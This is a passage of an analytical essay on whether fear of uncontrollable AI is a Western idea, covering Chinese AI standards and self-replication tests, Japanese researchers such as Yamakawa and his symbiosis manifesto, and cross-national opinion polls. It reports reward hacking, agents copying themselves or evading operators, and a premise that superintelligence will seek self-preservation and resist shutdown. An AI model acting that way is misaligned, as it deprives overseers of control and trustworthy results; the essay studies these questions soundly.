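Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, used those rules in 2025 to argue that Western observers were imagining agreement. Under a standard released that March, developers must test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample questions treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the seventeen companies that had signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standard. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend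 exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts.

His evidence shows what Chinese companies must do to launch a product. It doesn't show that officials are insincere about loss of control, but it does show that existing tests could reveal little about that risk. An agent might satisfy a censor on all 2,000 questions and still copy itself to another computer when that helped with a task.

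Reports from the 2026 World AI Conference support both sides. In the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin says that people close to the regulators still understood safety as security and control of information, and that leading Chinese AI companies treated it as compliance. He expected proposals about loss of control to gain little support. In the same publication, Paul Triolo quotes a leading AI safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

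A major state-affiliated think tank took a position in between. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near future. Someone who accepts every step of the control argument could still make that judgement about timing. The think tank made it before TC260 wrote that AI was already improving itself.

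Both readings can be right, because they rest on different evidence. Sheehan and Singer studied what officials write about future systems, while Colville and Graylin looked at what companies have to do now. The two kinds of control are also compatible, since a party that wants to supervise all public information has a strong reason to fear a machine that nobody supervises. But a party with that motive might be satisfied with a very capable system that obeyed only the party. Dubarle had a similar fear about governments in 1948.

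Official language about loss of control can also serve other purposes. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes state media on American calls in September 2026 to slow AI development. *China Daily* called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. *Global Times* used the loss-of-control argument to oppose restrictions on Chinese AI, warning that excluding China from AI innovation would raise the risk. An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought the government had put AI safety on its agenda without making up its mind.

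China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for AI agents, which should be better evidence than any speech of how seriously officials take loss of control. If the standard makes companies test whether agents escape, copy themselves or evade their operators, the official concern has real consequences. If it covers only data leaks and forbidden content, Colville's reading will look stronger. TC260's earlier work gives some support to both possibilities. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a 90-page TC260 study that identifies eleven threats from agents. Most are near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the study also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

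### Chinese tests of the imported ideas

Official concern does not show that the control argument is sound, since a government can adopt a false idea from abroad as easily as a true one. Chinese researchers can add evidence by testing AI systems. For example, they developed SALAD-Bench, a set of tests for whether AI systems help with harmful activities, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and psychological manipulation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* mentions Chinese work that measures the risk of agents copying themselves.

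The researchers may have learned from English-language authors what to look for, but their results, such as those from a simple test of whether an AI system can copy itself, aren't taken from anyone's opinion.

1. Researchers give an agent a task and the means to copy itself to another computer.
2. They neither ask it to copy itself nor suggest that it should.
3. They run the test many times and count how often it does so.

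A Chinese researcher who has read Bostrom and one who hasn't would get the same count from the same system. A count of zero would be evidence against the prediction for that system. If the researchers had told the agent to copy itself, they would have learned only whether it could, not whether it tends to.

Imported ideas can still affect the result through the text that language models learn from, which may well include stories and essays about machines that escape. A Chinese model that copies itself may be reproducing a plot that an American author invented. It would be just as hard to control, but its behaviour would be weaker evidence for the claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist. Researchers could investigate this by training otherwise similar models with and without such texts.

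Concordia AI has tested many models over time and gives the main results in the titles of its reports in *AI Safety in China*. In the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of its testing platform in July, so changes to the tests may explain part of the rise.

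Developers also run into the value-specification problem in their daily work. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported on how DeepSeek reduces "reward hacking", in which an agent earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. The term comes from English-language research, but a coding agent that fakes its results is a faulty product, and a company's engineers would have to deal with that even if they had never heard of Wiener or Bostrom.

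## Researchers in Japan who work on AGI safety

The Japanese researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa was already trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that humans can do, when he came to AGI safety. Chinese researchers, by contrast, mostly learned from English-language authors which dangers to test for. According to Yamakawa's biography on a forum for alignment researchers, he joined Fujitsu's laboratories in 1992 and founded an AI laboratory at the internet company Dwango in 2014.

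In August 2015 he started the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit organisation that promotes AI modelled on the whole brain. Arakawa and Yamakawa's *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* gives WBAI's purpose as supporting research on AI with human-like abilities. The abstract lists seminars, hackathons and software platforms among WBAI's activities and does not mention safety.

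### An AI laid out like a brain

Yamakawa's main reason for copying the brain is speed. Yamakawa (2021) argues in *The whole brain architecture approach* that there are far too many ways to combine learning programs for engineers to try them all. The brain already has general intelligence, so copying its layout narrows the search. Few people understand both neuroscience and software, so he divides the work.

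1. Neuroscience specialists map which groups of nerve cells send signals to which others. The smallest unit on the map is a group of similar cells in one place.
2. They pick a region, decide what it does as a whole, and split that job into smaller functions that fit the wiring. They list as many ways of splitting it as they can, then reject those that conflict with other findings.
3. Programmers write a software component for each function. They start with simple fixed rules and gradually replace them with learning programs, which makes it easier to keep the whole system close to the intended behaviour.
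4. Evaluators compare the software's structure and activity with the brain's. They could also disable part of it and see whether it fails as an injured brain does.

For example, certain cells in the basal ganglia, a region deep in the brain, release dopamine. The matching software component calculates how far results differ from the system's predictions, and the other components learn from that error.

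People might also understand such a machine more easily, since each part has a stated job and a counterpart in the brain. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yamakawa said copying the brain would make it easier to create an AI with human behaviour and values. He expected people could communicate with it relatively easily even if it became superintelligent. His colleague Arakawa (2019) suggested in a slide presentation that simulated humans might help explain machine-learning systems whose workings are hidden. Arakawa admitted that some humans are "really bad", but hoped simulations would help researchers understand that badness and control it in AI.

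That is a lot to hope for, because people have similar brains and still misjudge one another's motives, and a label on a component doesn't show what the program inside it has learned. Zhao Tingyang would object to the human values themselves, since people fight over them. Success could also bring the danger closer. Yamakawa wants to accelerate AGI development, and in 2017 he said that a human-level system could immediately start producing AI researchers that work around the clock. The safety benefit therefore depends on a brain-like system arriving before less understandable ones.

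This now looks unlikely. In 2017 Yamakawa averaged the estimates of people involved in WBAI and got 2030 for human-level AGI. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) concede in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)* that the approach struggles to produce large-scale systems. Companies have meanwhile built very capable AI without following a map of the brain. The project also has little public support. Yamakawa, Fukawa and Tawatsuji (2022) opened a monthly crowdfunding campaign, but wrote no progress report for February 2025 because they had no supporters at the time. WBAI was still active in spring 2026, when Yamakawa invited nominations until the end of May (*WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, 2026).

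### Contact with alignment researchers abroad

By 2017 WBAI was working with the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. That February the institute published the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines on AI research, ethics and long-term problems. In a post quoted on the bookmarking site Hatena, WBAI wrote that the principles had greatly influenced its philosophy and that it had helped translate them into Japanese. The institute interviewed Yamakawa two months after publishing the principles, so his comments on safety in that interview don't show what he thought before WBAI had contact with the institute.

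Groups devoted to safety came later. AI Safety Tokyo says it was founded in January 2023 and aims to get academics, students and professionals in Japan working on AI safety. Its main activity is a weekly seminar, which it advertises in English. Its list of members and guests includes staff of the company Noeon Research.

In March 2023 the British company Conjecture and the Japanese company Araya held a two-day Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* (2023) lists 65 participants: 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 who took part online. All spoke English, though some were much less comfortable with it than others. They discussed at length the word "alignment", which translates badly into Japanese and so made the idea of a misaligned system harder to grasp.

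Conjecture wrote that people in Japan already discussed AI safety but had paid very little attention to alignment. In a survey after the event, nearly all the Japanese respondents said they now knew more about alignment. Some participants began translating alignment texts into Japanese, and Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time. Conjecture could not tell whether the interest would last. In July 2024 the organisers of an AI safety conference in Tokyo linked to Conjecture's account in a post and invited readers to come the following year.

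The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), which has Yamakawa as one of its directors, brought some of these people together. Takahashi, a researcher at the national institute RIKEN, introduced it to an international audience in June 2024 (Takahashi 2024). Kadoi, a Japanese commenter on LessWrong, reports that at a symposium celebrating its founding, speakers from the government's AI safety institute and an industry association said they wanted to work with it. ALIGN invited Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in the United States to its first webinar, and its eleventh featured David Dalrymple of a British government research agency.

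Its members also do theoretical work. In a 2025 paper, Yusuke Hayashi and Takahashi studied the kind of ideal agent Hutter defined. AI Safety Tokyo summarises their finding as a natural tendency for such agents to expand their control over future states, and connects it with the risks of curiosity-driven systems. So although Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent doesn't cheat, an agent designed to learn may still gain by controlling more of its surroundings.

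### Preparing for a superintelligence that people can't control

At the 2023 conference, a senior RIKEN researcher said that controlling a superintelligence was obviously impossible, "but living alongside one seems possible". Yamakawa had moved towards the same view over several years. In 2017 he imagined a society of AIs and enhanced humans too complex for anyone to understand fully, but thought people could still control its basic direction. In a 2019 lecture, *The Future of AI* (Embassy of Japan in Bulgaria), he wanted people to "take control" of advanced AI and also prepare to live with it.

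He had given up that assumption by 2024. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, he calls for a new field of research that starts from these premises.

1. A superintelligence beyond human control will very probably arrive, and people will find it hard to stop its development.
2. A superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve itself.
3. People should therefore look for ways to survive and adapt while keeping as many of their present values as they can.

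Yamakawa accepts that superintelligence may be more than a century away, that people may decide to stop developing it, or that somebody may find a way to control it. In any of those cases, nobody would need the preparations.

The research would cover what a superintelligence might want, how people could influence it and how people should adapt. Yamakawa would simulate societies of AI agents to study whether the agents develop altruism towards all intelligent life. He also suggests making a superintelligence believe that people have various ways to switch it off, though he warns that such a bluff could destroy its trust in people.

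Yamakawa (2024) gives his older project a place in this programme in *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-Brain-Type AI as a Bridge between Superintelligence and Humanity"). He criticises alignment research for treating a superintelligence as a tool. He would recognise it as having rights and have humans and the superintelligence adjust to each other, which he calls "mutual alignment". A brain-like AGI could help because it would think like a person but at nearly the speed of a superintelligence. But people who can't follow the superintelligence would need another machine to check the brain-like AGI's account of it, the same difficulty that Lem's human controllers faced.

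On 13 June 2025 Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a one-sentence statement for people to sign. It calls for humans and AIs to "live in symbiosis and flourish together", much as Zeng and colleagues had proposed in Beijing that April. Early signatories included the neural-network theorist Shunichi Amari, the US-based safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase.

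Six days later The Japan Times ran a column by Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke about the proposal, which NDTV also published as *Make the robot your colleague not overlord*. She summed up Yamakawa's proposal as joining AI as an equal partner if people can't keep it from becoming smarter than they are. Her first response was "Well, kumbaya", and she expected few people to listen. But she thought there might be merit in seeing the machines as colleagues, and she wanted governments and universities to pay for safety research independent of AI companies. The word "colleague" makes the proposal sound milder than it is, because Yamakawa is preparing for a system that, unlike a colleague, nobody can dismiss.

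His supporters have since organised. Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes a July 2025 meeting for people interested in the manifesto but unsure about signing it. Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* covers a discussion of "AI immune systems", which would respond to AIs that go wrong. On 1 January 2026 they formed a chapter within ALIGN. According to Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter (2026), the chapter had not settled its mission when it began, and its council of fourteen includes a phenomenologist, a legal philosopher and a neuroscientist. That March, JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol.41 No.2* (2026), an issue of the Japanese AI society's journal, carried an article by Yamakawa and Tawatsuji on the lasting value of brain-like AGI.

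### Why a superintelligence would agree to coexist

A reader of the manifesto's announcement on LessWrong objected that equal coexistence would require solving alignment or control, because an unaligned superintelligence would eventually do something catastrophic. Yamakawa's second premise strengthens the objection, since people who could switch the machine off would threaten its survival.

Yamakawa looks for reasons why a superintelligence might keep people around. They could be useful to it, as human game records were when AlphaGo began learning Go, though a later version learned the game without them. Yamakawa suggests estimating when a superintelligence would no longer need people. He also raises the possibility that it would naturally come to value truth, beauty and goodness. The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect this, and simulated agents can provide only weak evidence,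 because their behaviour depends on how researchers set up the simulation.

He has also said that people might one day care more about the survival of intelligence in general than about that of the human race. Someone who took that view could regard a future without humans as a partial success. Many who signed the manifesto to protect human well-being would presumably disagree.

Another reader answered the objection by arguing that the manifesto implies spending more on alignment and control, and that coexistence need not be equal. In this reader's view, the manifesto is meant to save something if control fails and the superintelligence is neither fully aligned nor fully hostile.

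This defence is reasonable, but it supports a much smaller claim. If the machine shares human goals, people hardly need the programme, and if it is indifferent to people, they have little to offer it. The programme's value therefore depends on how likely the cases in between are and whether preparation would change what such a machine does, and nobody has good estimates of either. The announcement warns only against relying on control alone, but because it contrasts "equal coexistence" with control and suppression, developers could take it as a reason to spend less on alignment. That would reduce the chance of getting the partly aligned machine that the programme depends on.

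### What is homegrown

WBAI has the best claim to be homegrown. A Japanese researcher started it, and the Japanese education ministry and Dwango funded his 2021 work on its method. The 2023 groups had closer foreign ties. A British company helped organise the alignment conference, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which belongs to the English-speaking effective altruism movement, gave the conference a grant.

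Research funded in Japan and first presented in Japanese can still draw on English-language ideas. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023) is a translation of work that Takahashi first presented in Japanese in 2018. Japanese public grants supported the work, but it cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Yamakawa's 2024 proposal has 23 references. Six are to his own work, and none of the other 17 is to a Japanese author. He takes the self-preservation premise from Omohundro and Bostrom. He also assumes the conclusion of the control argument and works out what to do next, so his agreement adds little evidence for that argument.

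Some Japanese concern about AI ethics predated WBAI's work with the Future of Life Institute. Yamakawa dates an ethics initiative of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence to May 2015. Under the society's later guidelines, future AI should follow the same ethical principles as AI researchers. But both came after Bostrom's book, and expecting AI to behave ethically is not the same as worrying that people will lose control of it.

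A debate in December 2019 looks more like a local case of multiple discovery. Yamakawa suggested online that the singularity might mark the limit of evolution's strategy, in which many separate, varied units compete locally. According to the WBAI account on Hatena, Kazuo Okanoya, who studies the evolution of language, and others replied that they had reached similar views at about the same time. They may have done so independently of one another, but the word "singularity" shows that they were not isolated from the English-language debate.

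The plan to live with an uncontrollable superintelligence is a real change to the borrowed argument. Yamakawa says that Japanese culture undoubtedly influenced it, and his manifesto's announcement appeals to a tradition of welcoming robots as companions. But in 2017 he had already spoken of spirits that dwell in all things and of the friendly robot Astro Boy, while still expecting people to steer the machines. The tradition may explain why coexistence attracted him once he had given up on control, but it doesn't explain why he gave up. He cites mainly British and American authors for that.

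## What surveys show about fear of AI catastrophe across countries

Yamakawa's group and the Chinese scientists who test AI systems for loss of control are few in number, so polls are a better guide than their work to what most people in Japan or China think. In spring 2026, 67 per cent of Canadians said that AI products made them nervous, compared with 31 per cent of Japanese people. Figures like these are weak evidence that fear of uncontrollable machines is found mainly in English-speaking countries, because few pollsters have asked about that fear and people can be nervous about AI for several different reasons.

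- Unease is nervousness about AI, whatever the cause. A translator who expects to lose her job may feel it.
- Expected harm is the belief that AI will do people more harm than good.
- Belief in catastrophe is the belief that AI could cause human extinction or permanently escape human control.

A person can feel uneasy about AI, expect it to do harm, or believe it could cause a catastrophe without holding the other two attitudes. Someone who gives AI a 90 per cent chance of curing most diseases and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone could truthfully tell a pollster that AI will probably help people. Only belief in catastrophe bears directly on the core arguments, but pollsters have mostly measured unease and expected harm.

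### Who is uneasy and who expects harm

Gallup surveyed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories for the 2021 World Risk Poll. Interviewers described AI as machines or robots that already exist and can "think and make decisions on their own", then asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39 per cent expected help, 28 per cent expected harm, and 30 per cent had no opinion or did not know, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022).

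East Asians were the most hopeful, with 57 per cent expecting AI to help and 13 per cent expecting harm. Eastern Africa was the most pessimistic region, with 51 per cent expecting harm. The figure was 62 per cent in Tanzania, compared with 34 per cent in the United States. English-language books on superintelligence are unlikely to explain this pessimism. The Foundation suggests more ordinary reasons, for example that countries which only buy a new technology gain less from it than those which develop it, and that people with less education may fear losing their jobs to machines.

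For its AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. It asked whether they agreed or disagreed with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". The table compares 2021 figures from Lloyd's Register Foundation with 2026 figures from Ipsos for six countries that appear in both polls.

| Country | AI will mostly harm (2021) | AI will mostly help (2021) | AI products make me nervous (2026) | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (2026) |
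|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 32% | 64% | 38% |
| Sweden | 14% | 58% | 57% | 47% |
| Germany | 20% | 59% | 41% | 37% |
| China | 13% | 56% | 40% | 85% |
| South Korea | 15% | 70% | 40% | 67% |
| Japan | 13% | 62% | 31% | 50% |

The two polls asked different questions, so the table is useful for comparing countries within a column but not for measuring change since 2021. Nervousness and a poor opinion of AI don't always go together. Germans are about as likely as Americans to see more benefits than drawbacks, but far fewer are nervous. The shares of Germans and Chinese who are nervous are within a percentage point of each other, but more than twice as many Chinese respondents see more benefits than drawbacks.

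Nervousness about AI is highest in mainly English-speaking countries. In Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United States, Ireland and Britain, between 62 and 67 per cent of people told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous. India, at 63 per cent, was the only other country in that range. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) likewise shows distrust of AI almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, an August 2025 poll of nine countries, 25 to 28 per cent of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States thought AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 49 per cent in Spain.

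These countries share much of their news and many of their films and books, so Galton's problem applies, and they are closer to one independent case than to six. Their unease may also have little to do with superintelligence. When YouGov asked about AI's effect on job security, Britons who saw a bad effect outnumbered those who saw a good one by 56 percentage points. In Italy and Spain, slightly more people saw a good effect than a bad one. Religion may also matter. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 25 per cent of Americans who called religion important in their daily lives expected AI to mostly help people, compared with 43 per cent of other Americans. But even the less religious Americans were much less hopeful than South Koreans, so religion can explain only part of the difference.

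The Anglosphere stands out less when pollsters ask the question differently. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The survey included 28,333 adults outside the United States. Futurism reports that concern was most common in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil, and that no more than 30 per cent of adults in any country were more excited than concerned.

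Yet a year later, only 45 per cent of Italians and 41 per cent of Brazilians told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, below the 32-country average of 50 per cent. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that Brazilians were then among the most hopeful people in a June 2026 survey by the British firm Public First. Opinion in Brazil may have changed between the polls, but differences in questions and samples could also explain the results. A single poll is therefore weak evidence that people in Brazil, or any other country, are especially afraid of AI.

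### Extinction and loss of control

Polls that ask about catastrophe seldom cover many countries. By August 2025, Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* had collected 1,785 questions about AI from 50 countries and grouped similar ones together. One group had three questions on concern about extinction, all from one country, and 54 per cent of respondents agreed. Another had five questions on how people perceive the risk of extinction, from two countries, and 28 per cent agreed. The difference may be due as much to the wording of the questions as to the respondents' nationality.

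In its nine-country poll, YouGov gave people a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to pick the three most likely. Between 9 and 16 per cent in each country chose robots or AI, whereas 53 to 65 per cent chose nuclear war.

A ranking like this doesn't show how likely people think the event is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction through AI at 5 per cent would leave AI out if she considered nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic more likely, while someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible might still include AI because he needs a third choice.

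Still, the answers suggest that much of the Anglosphere's pessimism about AI comes from worries other than extinction. In the four English-speaking countries, 31 to 36 per cent of people thought AI's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, but no more than 16 per cent in any country put AI among the most likely causes of extinction. Roughly half or more of the pessimists therefore left it out, and most of them were presumably worried about something else, such as jobs or false news. Across all nine countries, the share who chose AI as a likely cause of extinction varied by only 7 percentage points, compared with 24 points on whether AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. But all nine countries are Western, so the poll can't show whether people in Japan or China take the risk of extinction more or less seriously.

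Public First surveyed a wider range of places, polling more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, Poland, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam, though not China. Just over a third placed the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. Zhang and Johnson list loss of human control over advanced AI among the most common fears, alongside lost jobs and misuse by criminals or other bad actors. Many respondents described AI that "takes control".

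This is the best evidence that the conclusion of the control argument is now familiar to people in many parts of the world, but we can learn little from it about their reasons. A respondent who imagines AI taking control may be thinking of Lem's regulator, which gets around a human veto by looking for another method, or of a film in which robots take revenge. Zhang and Johnson also give no figures by country for this fear, so it might be common in Canada and rare in Vietnam.

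In 2021 Gallup asked a question that also touches on control: whether people would feel safe in a car without a human driver. Worldwide, 27 per cent said yes, and the share was no higher than 45 per cent in any country. Most South Koreans expected AI to help their country, but most would not have felt safe in a driverless car. Many people therefore shared Wiener's dislike of a self-steering car without a handle, including in countries where people are calm about AI in general. But people can reasonably distrust a driverless car because they think its computer is too stupid, which is nearly the opposite of the superintelligence argument.

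AI researchers are more likely than the public to know the core arguments. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3 per cent of the researchers it surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. More chose malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) or jobs (7 per cent). These answers, like YouGov's ranking, show which risks worry people most. A researcher who thinks AI has a small but real chance of causing extinction could still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening.

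Even a large gap between the survey answers of, for example, Asian and American researchers would be poor evidence of where the arguments came from. Researchers everywhere read many of the same English-language papers, and the Chinese engineers who wrote about the treacherous turn in 2021 took the idea from Bostrom. Expert surveys are better for measuring how many people reject an argument they have already encountered, if pollsters ask about the argument itself.

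### A comparison of Germany and China

For *AI Perceptions Across Cultures* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues gave 52 people in Germany and 60 in China short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Several of these statements are close to the core arguments for AI risk. Participants rated how likely each statement was to come true, how risky and how useful the result would be, and how they felt about it overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

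| In ten years, AI … | Expectation, China | Expectation, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| is more intelligent than humans | +7 | +39 |
| can optimise itself | +10 | +22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −37 | 0 |
| considers humans as a threat | −23 | −41 |
| destroys humanity | −19 | −54 |

German participants were more inclined to expect AI that people can't control, while Chinese participants were less firm in rejecting the idea that AI would destroy humanity. If the same pattern held in both populations, neither country would be simply more afraid than the other.

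The samples are too small to establish a difference between the countries. Each participant saw only 15 of the 71 statements, so on average about a dozen people or fewer in each country rated each statement. With eleven answers, if two people moved from one end of the scale to the other, the German average would change by about 36 points, as large as the gap on whether AI will destroy humanity. The participants were also mostly young, highly educated people whom the researchers reached through friends, colleagues and relatives.

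Some of the ratings are odd enough to raise doubts about how participants read the questions. German participants gave AI that destroys humanity a risk score of −21, on the safe side of neutral, but gave AI that increases social justice +83, the highest risk score of any item. Some may have let how likely they thought an event was affect their rating of how bad it would be, or a few careless answers may have decided the result.

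The averages across all 71 statements rest on far more answers. On these averages, the Chinese participants saw more benefit and less risk in AI and felt better about it overall. Brauner and colleagues note that a 2022 German–Chinese comparison by Sindermann and colleagues also found greater acceptance of AI among Chinese participants but could not confirm any difference in fear. One population can apparently be more accepting of AI than another without being less afraid of it.

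### What makes countries hard to compare

Small changes in a survey question can affect the answers. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) prints the AI question from both 2019 and 2021. In 2019, AI was one of three items, alongside genetically modified food and nuclear power, and was described as machines that "can think and make decisions". In 2021, AI had a separate question, which came after the one about driverless cars. The new wording said that such machines already existed and that they decide "on their own". The Foundation's lists for 2023 and 2025 contain no AI question, so the series can't show how opinion changed after the release of ChatGPT.

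The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* reports that in 2019, 47 per cent of North Americans and 9 per cent of people in China expected AI to be mostly harmful. Two years later, the figures were 34 per cent in the United States and 13 per cent in China. Attitudes may have converged, but the question's wording also changed, which could have affected the two populations differently. The Oxford researchers who analysed the 2019 data may also have treated people without an opinion differently from the later survey.

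Translation adds to the problem. Someone translating "nervous" into Chinese can choose *jinzhang*, which is what people feel before an exam, or a word closer to "worried". The choice could easily shift the answers by several points, and no statistical correction can recover how the same people would have answered if the survey had used the other word.

Pollsters also reach different kinds of people. In 2021, 44 per cent of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help their country, compared with 28 per cent of those without it. Only 27 per cent of people in Central and Western Africa had used the internet in the previous month, so an online poll there would miss most of the population and probably make people there seem more hopeful than they are. This may partly explain why Nigerians were the most positive of all in Public First's survey, although five years earlier people in every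 African region had been more likely to expect harm than help. Pew Research Center interviewed people by phone, face to face or online, depending on the country. It used two American samples that it says it cannot directly compare, so it left the United States out of part of its analysis.

People in some countries may agree with almost any survey statement, while people in others avoid strong answers. One rough correction is to take the share of people who agree that AI makes them excited and subtract the share who agree that it makes them nervous, since a habit of agreeing would raise both. In the Ipsos figures, 79 per cent of respondents in India were excited and 63 per cent were nervous, compared with 47 and 31 per cent in Japan. The difference is 16 points in both countries, even though the share who were nervous was about twice as high in India. The correction still leaves a large gap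 between China (plus 43) and the United States (minus 31), so habits of answering can't explain all the differences between countries.

Politics may explain some of what remains. Gallup could not ask people in China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates whether they had experienced discrimination, which shows that polling there is restricted. The Chinese government treats AI as a national priority, so telling a stranger that it will harm the country comes close to criticising official policy. Some people probably soften their answers, though nobody knows how many. Others may sincerely hold a favourable view that state media encouraged. Brauner and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which people who used the media more saw more benefits in AI but no fewer risks.

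Repeated figures can also make a finding look better supported than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) bases a chart of global opinion on Ipsos's surveys from 2022 to 2025, so someone who cites both Stanford and Ipsos for the same trend has only one source.

### Shared fear and informed calm

Even a perfect poll showing that people in every country feared losing control of AI would not show that the fear arose independently in any of them. Ipsos found that nervousness had risen in every country since its first AI Monitor in 2022, and that almost all of the rise came in the first year, when ChatGPT became widely available. People in very different places were reacting to the same product and many of the same headlines. A historian would expect widespread fear in 2026 whether the control argument spread from English-language authors or arose separately in ten countries, so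 finding it would not make either theory more likely.

The polls also began too late to show whether fear of AI arose independently. Gallup first asked the World Risk Poll's AI question in 2019, five years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decades after films had made rebellious robots familiar. A letter or lecture from before people were exposed to such works would be better evidence than recent interviews.

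People's calm about AI catastrophe could be more informative if they stayed calm after learning the arguments that AI is dangerous. Their reasons could reveal a weak premise or an assumption that English-speaking authors hadn't noticed they were making. People who are calm because they have never heard the arguments don't provide this evidence.

Existing polls don't show informed calm in Japan or China, the obvious places to look for it. Only 48 per cent of Japanese respondents told Ipsos that they had a good understanding of what AI is, the lowest share of any country, so many may have given the subject little thought. In China 84 per cent claimed a good understanding, but someone can use a chatbot every day without having met the control argument. Chinese respondents were also hopeful, with 77 per cent expecting AI to improve their country's economy within three to five years. Such hopes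 can't explain why few Japanese respondents were nervous, since only 24 per cent of them expected an improvement, the same share as in the far more nervous United States.

Pollsters could test for informed calm by setting out the control argument in a few plain steps and asking people whether they had heard it before, whether it convinced them and, if not, which step they rejected. If well-informed people in China mostly denied that a machine could keep people from stopping it, critics could examine that step. If they only thought the danger was far off, their calm would not count against the argument.

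## The claim that AI existential risk is a Western idea

Some critics think that the fear of uncontrollable AI came out of Western history and reveals more about the West than about machines. If they are right, the core arguments describe no real danger, so it hardly matters whether a thinker in Warsaw or Beijing borrowed them or developed them independently. The case below combines arguments from several authors.

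1. People fear superintelligent machines because they assume that intelligence brings a will of its own, and that a will brings a drive to dominate.
2. They inherited this assumption from a Western past of Christianity, slavery and colonial rule.
3. Other cultures lack the assumption and therefore lack the fear.
4. AI existential risk (the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects) is therefore a projection of Western history onto machines.

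Few authors defend all four premises. Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, gives the fullest version of the first in Asia Times' *AGI dread owes more to sci-fi than real machine learning*. He describes a chain of assumptions leading from intelligence to goals, then to agency, will, and finally domination. He blames this chain on a Western philosophical tradition that treats intelligence as an inner property of an individual mind.

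Joi Ito, in MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, argues for the second and third premises. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) also supports the third, citing religious stories in which powerful beings live among people and then withdraw. But it concedes that worries about AI have some merit, so it does not endorse the fourth.

### A will, or only a goal

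Critics disagree about what frightens people in stories about AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) concludes that people fear a machine's desires rather than its intelligence. The New Statesman (2024) said nearly the opposite, that unlike vampires and zombies, which have appetites, imagined AI monsters almost always follow a single abstract principle and destroy humanity as a side effect. There are stories of both kinds, including Čapek's about robots that revolt and Bostrom's about a paperclip machine that follows its instructions.

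The first premise fits only the stories of revolt, because instrumental convergence doesn't require a will. A program that ranks plans by how long they would keep a website online could choose a plan that prevents its own shutdown, even if it has no wish to live. Whether a real system would choose such a plan depends on its abilities and on what its makers trained it to avoid.

Krikke accepts much of this. In his Asia Times article, he explains that safety researchers who say a model "seeks power" are describing a mathematical property of optimisation under imperfect rewards. He wants developers to design better objectives and submit to outside audits. His position is close to the value-specification argument. He objects when people go on to talk as if the model had intentions, but they could change their wording and keep the argument.

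Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* asks why a machine not shaped by natural selection would want to dominate anyone. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that intelligence makes a machine ambitious, but neither Bostrom nor Lem relies on that assumption. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, and Lem called the revolt of the machines a myth while explaining how people could still lose control.

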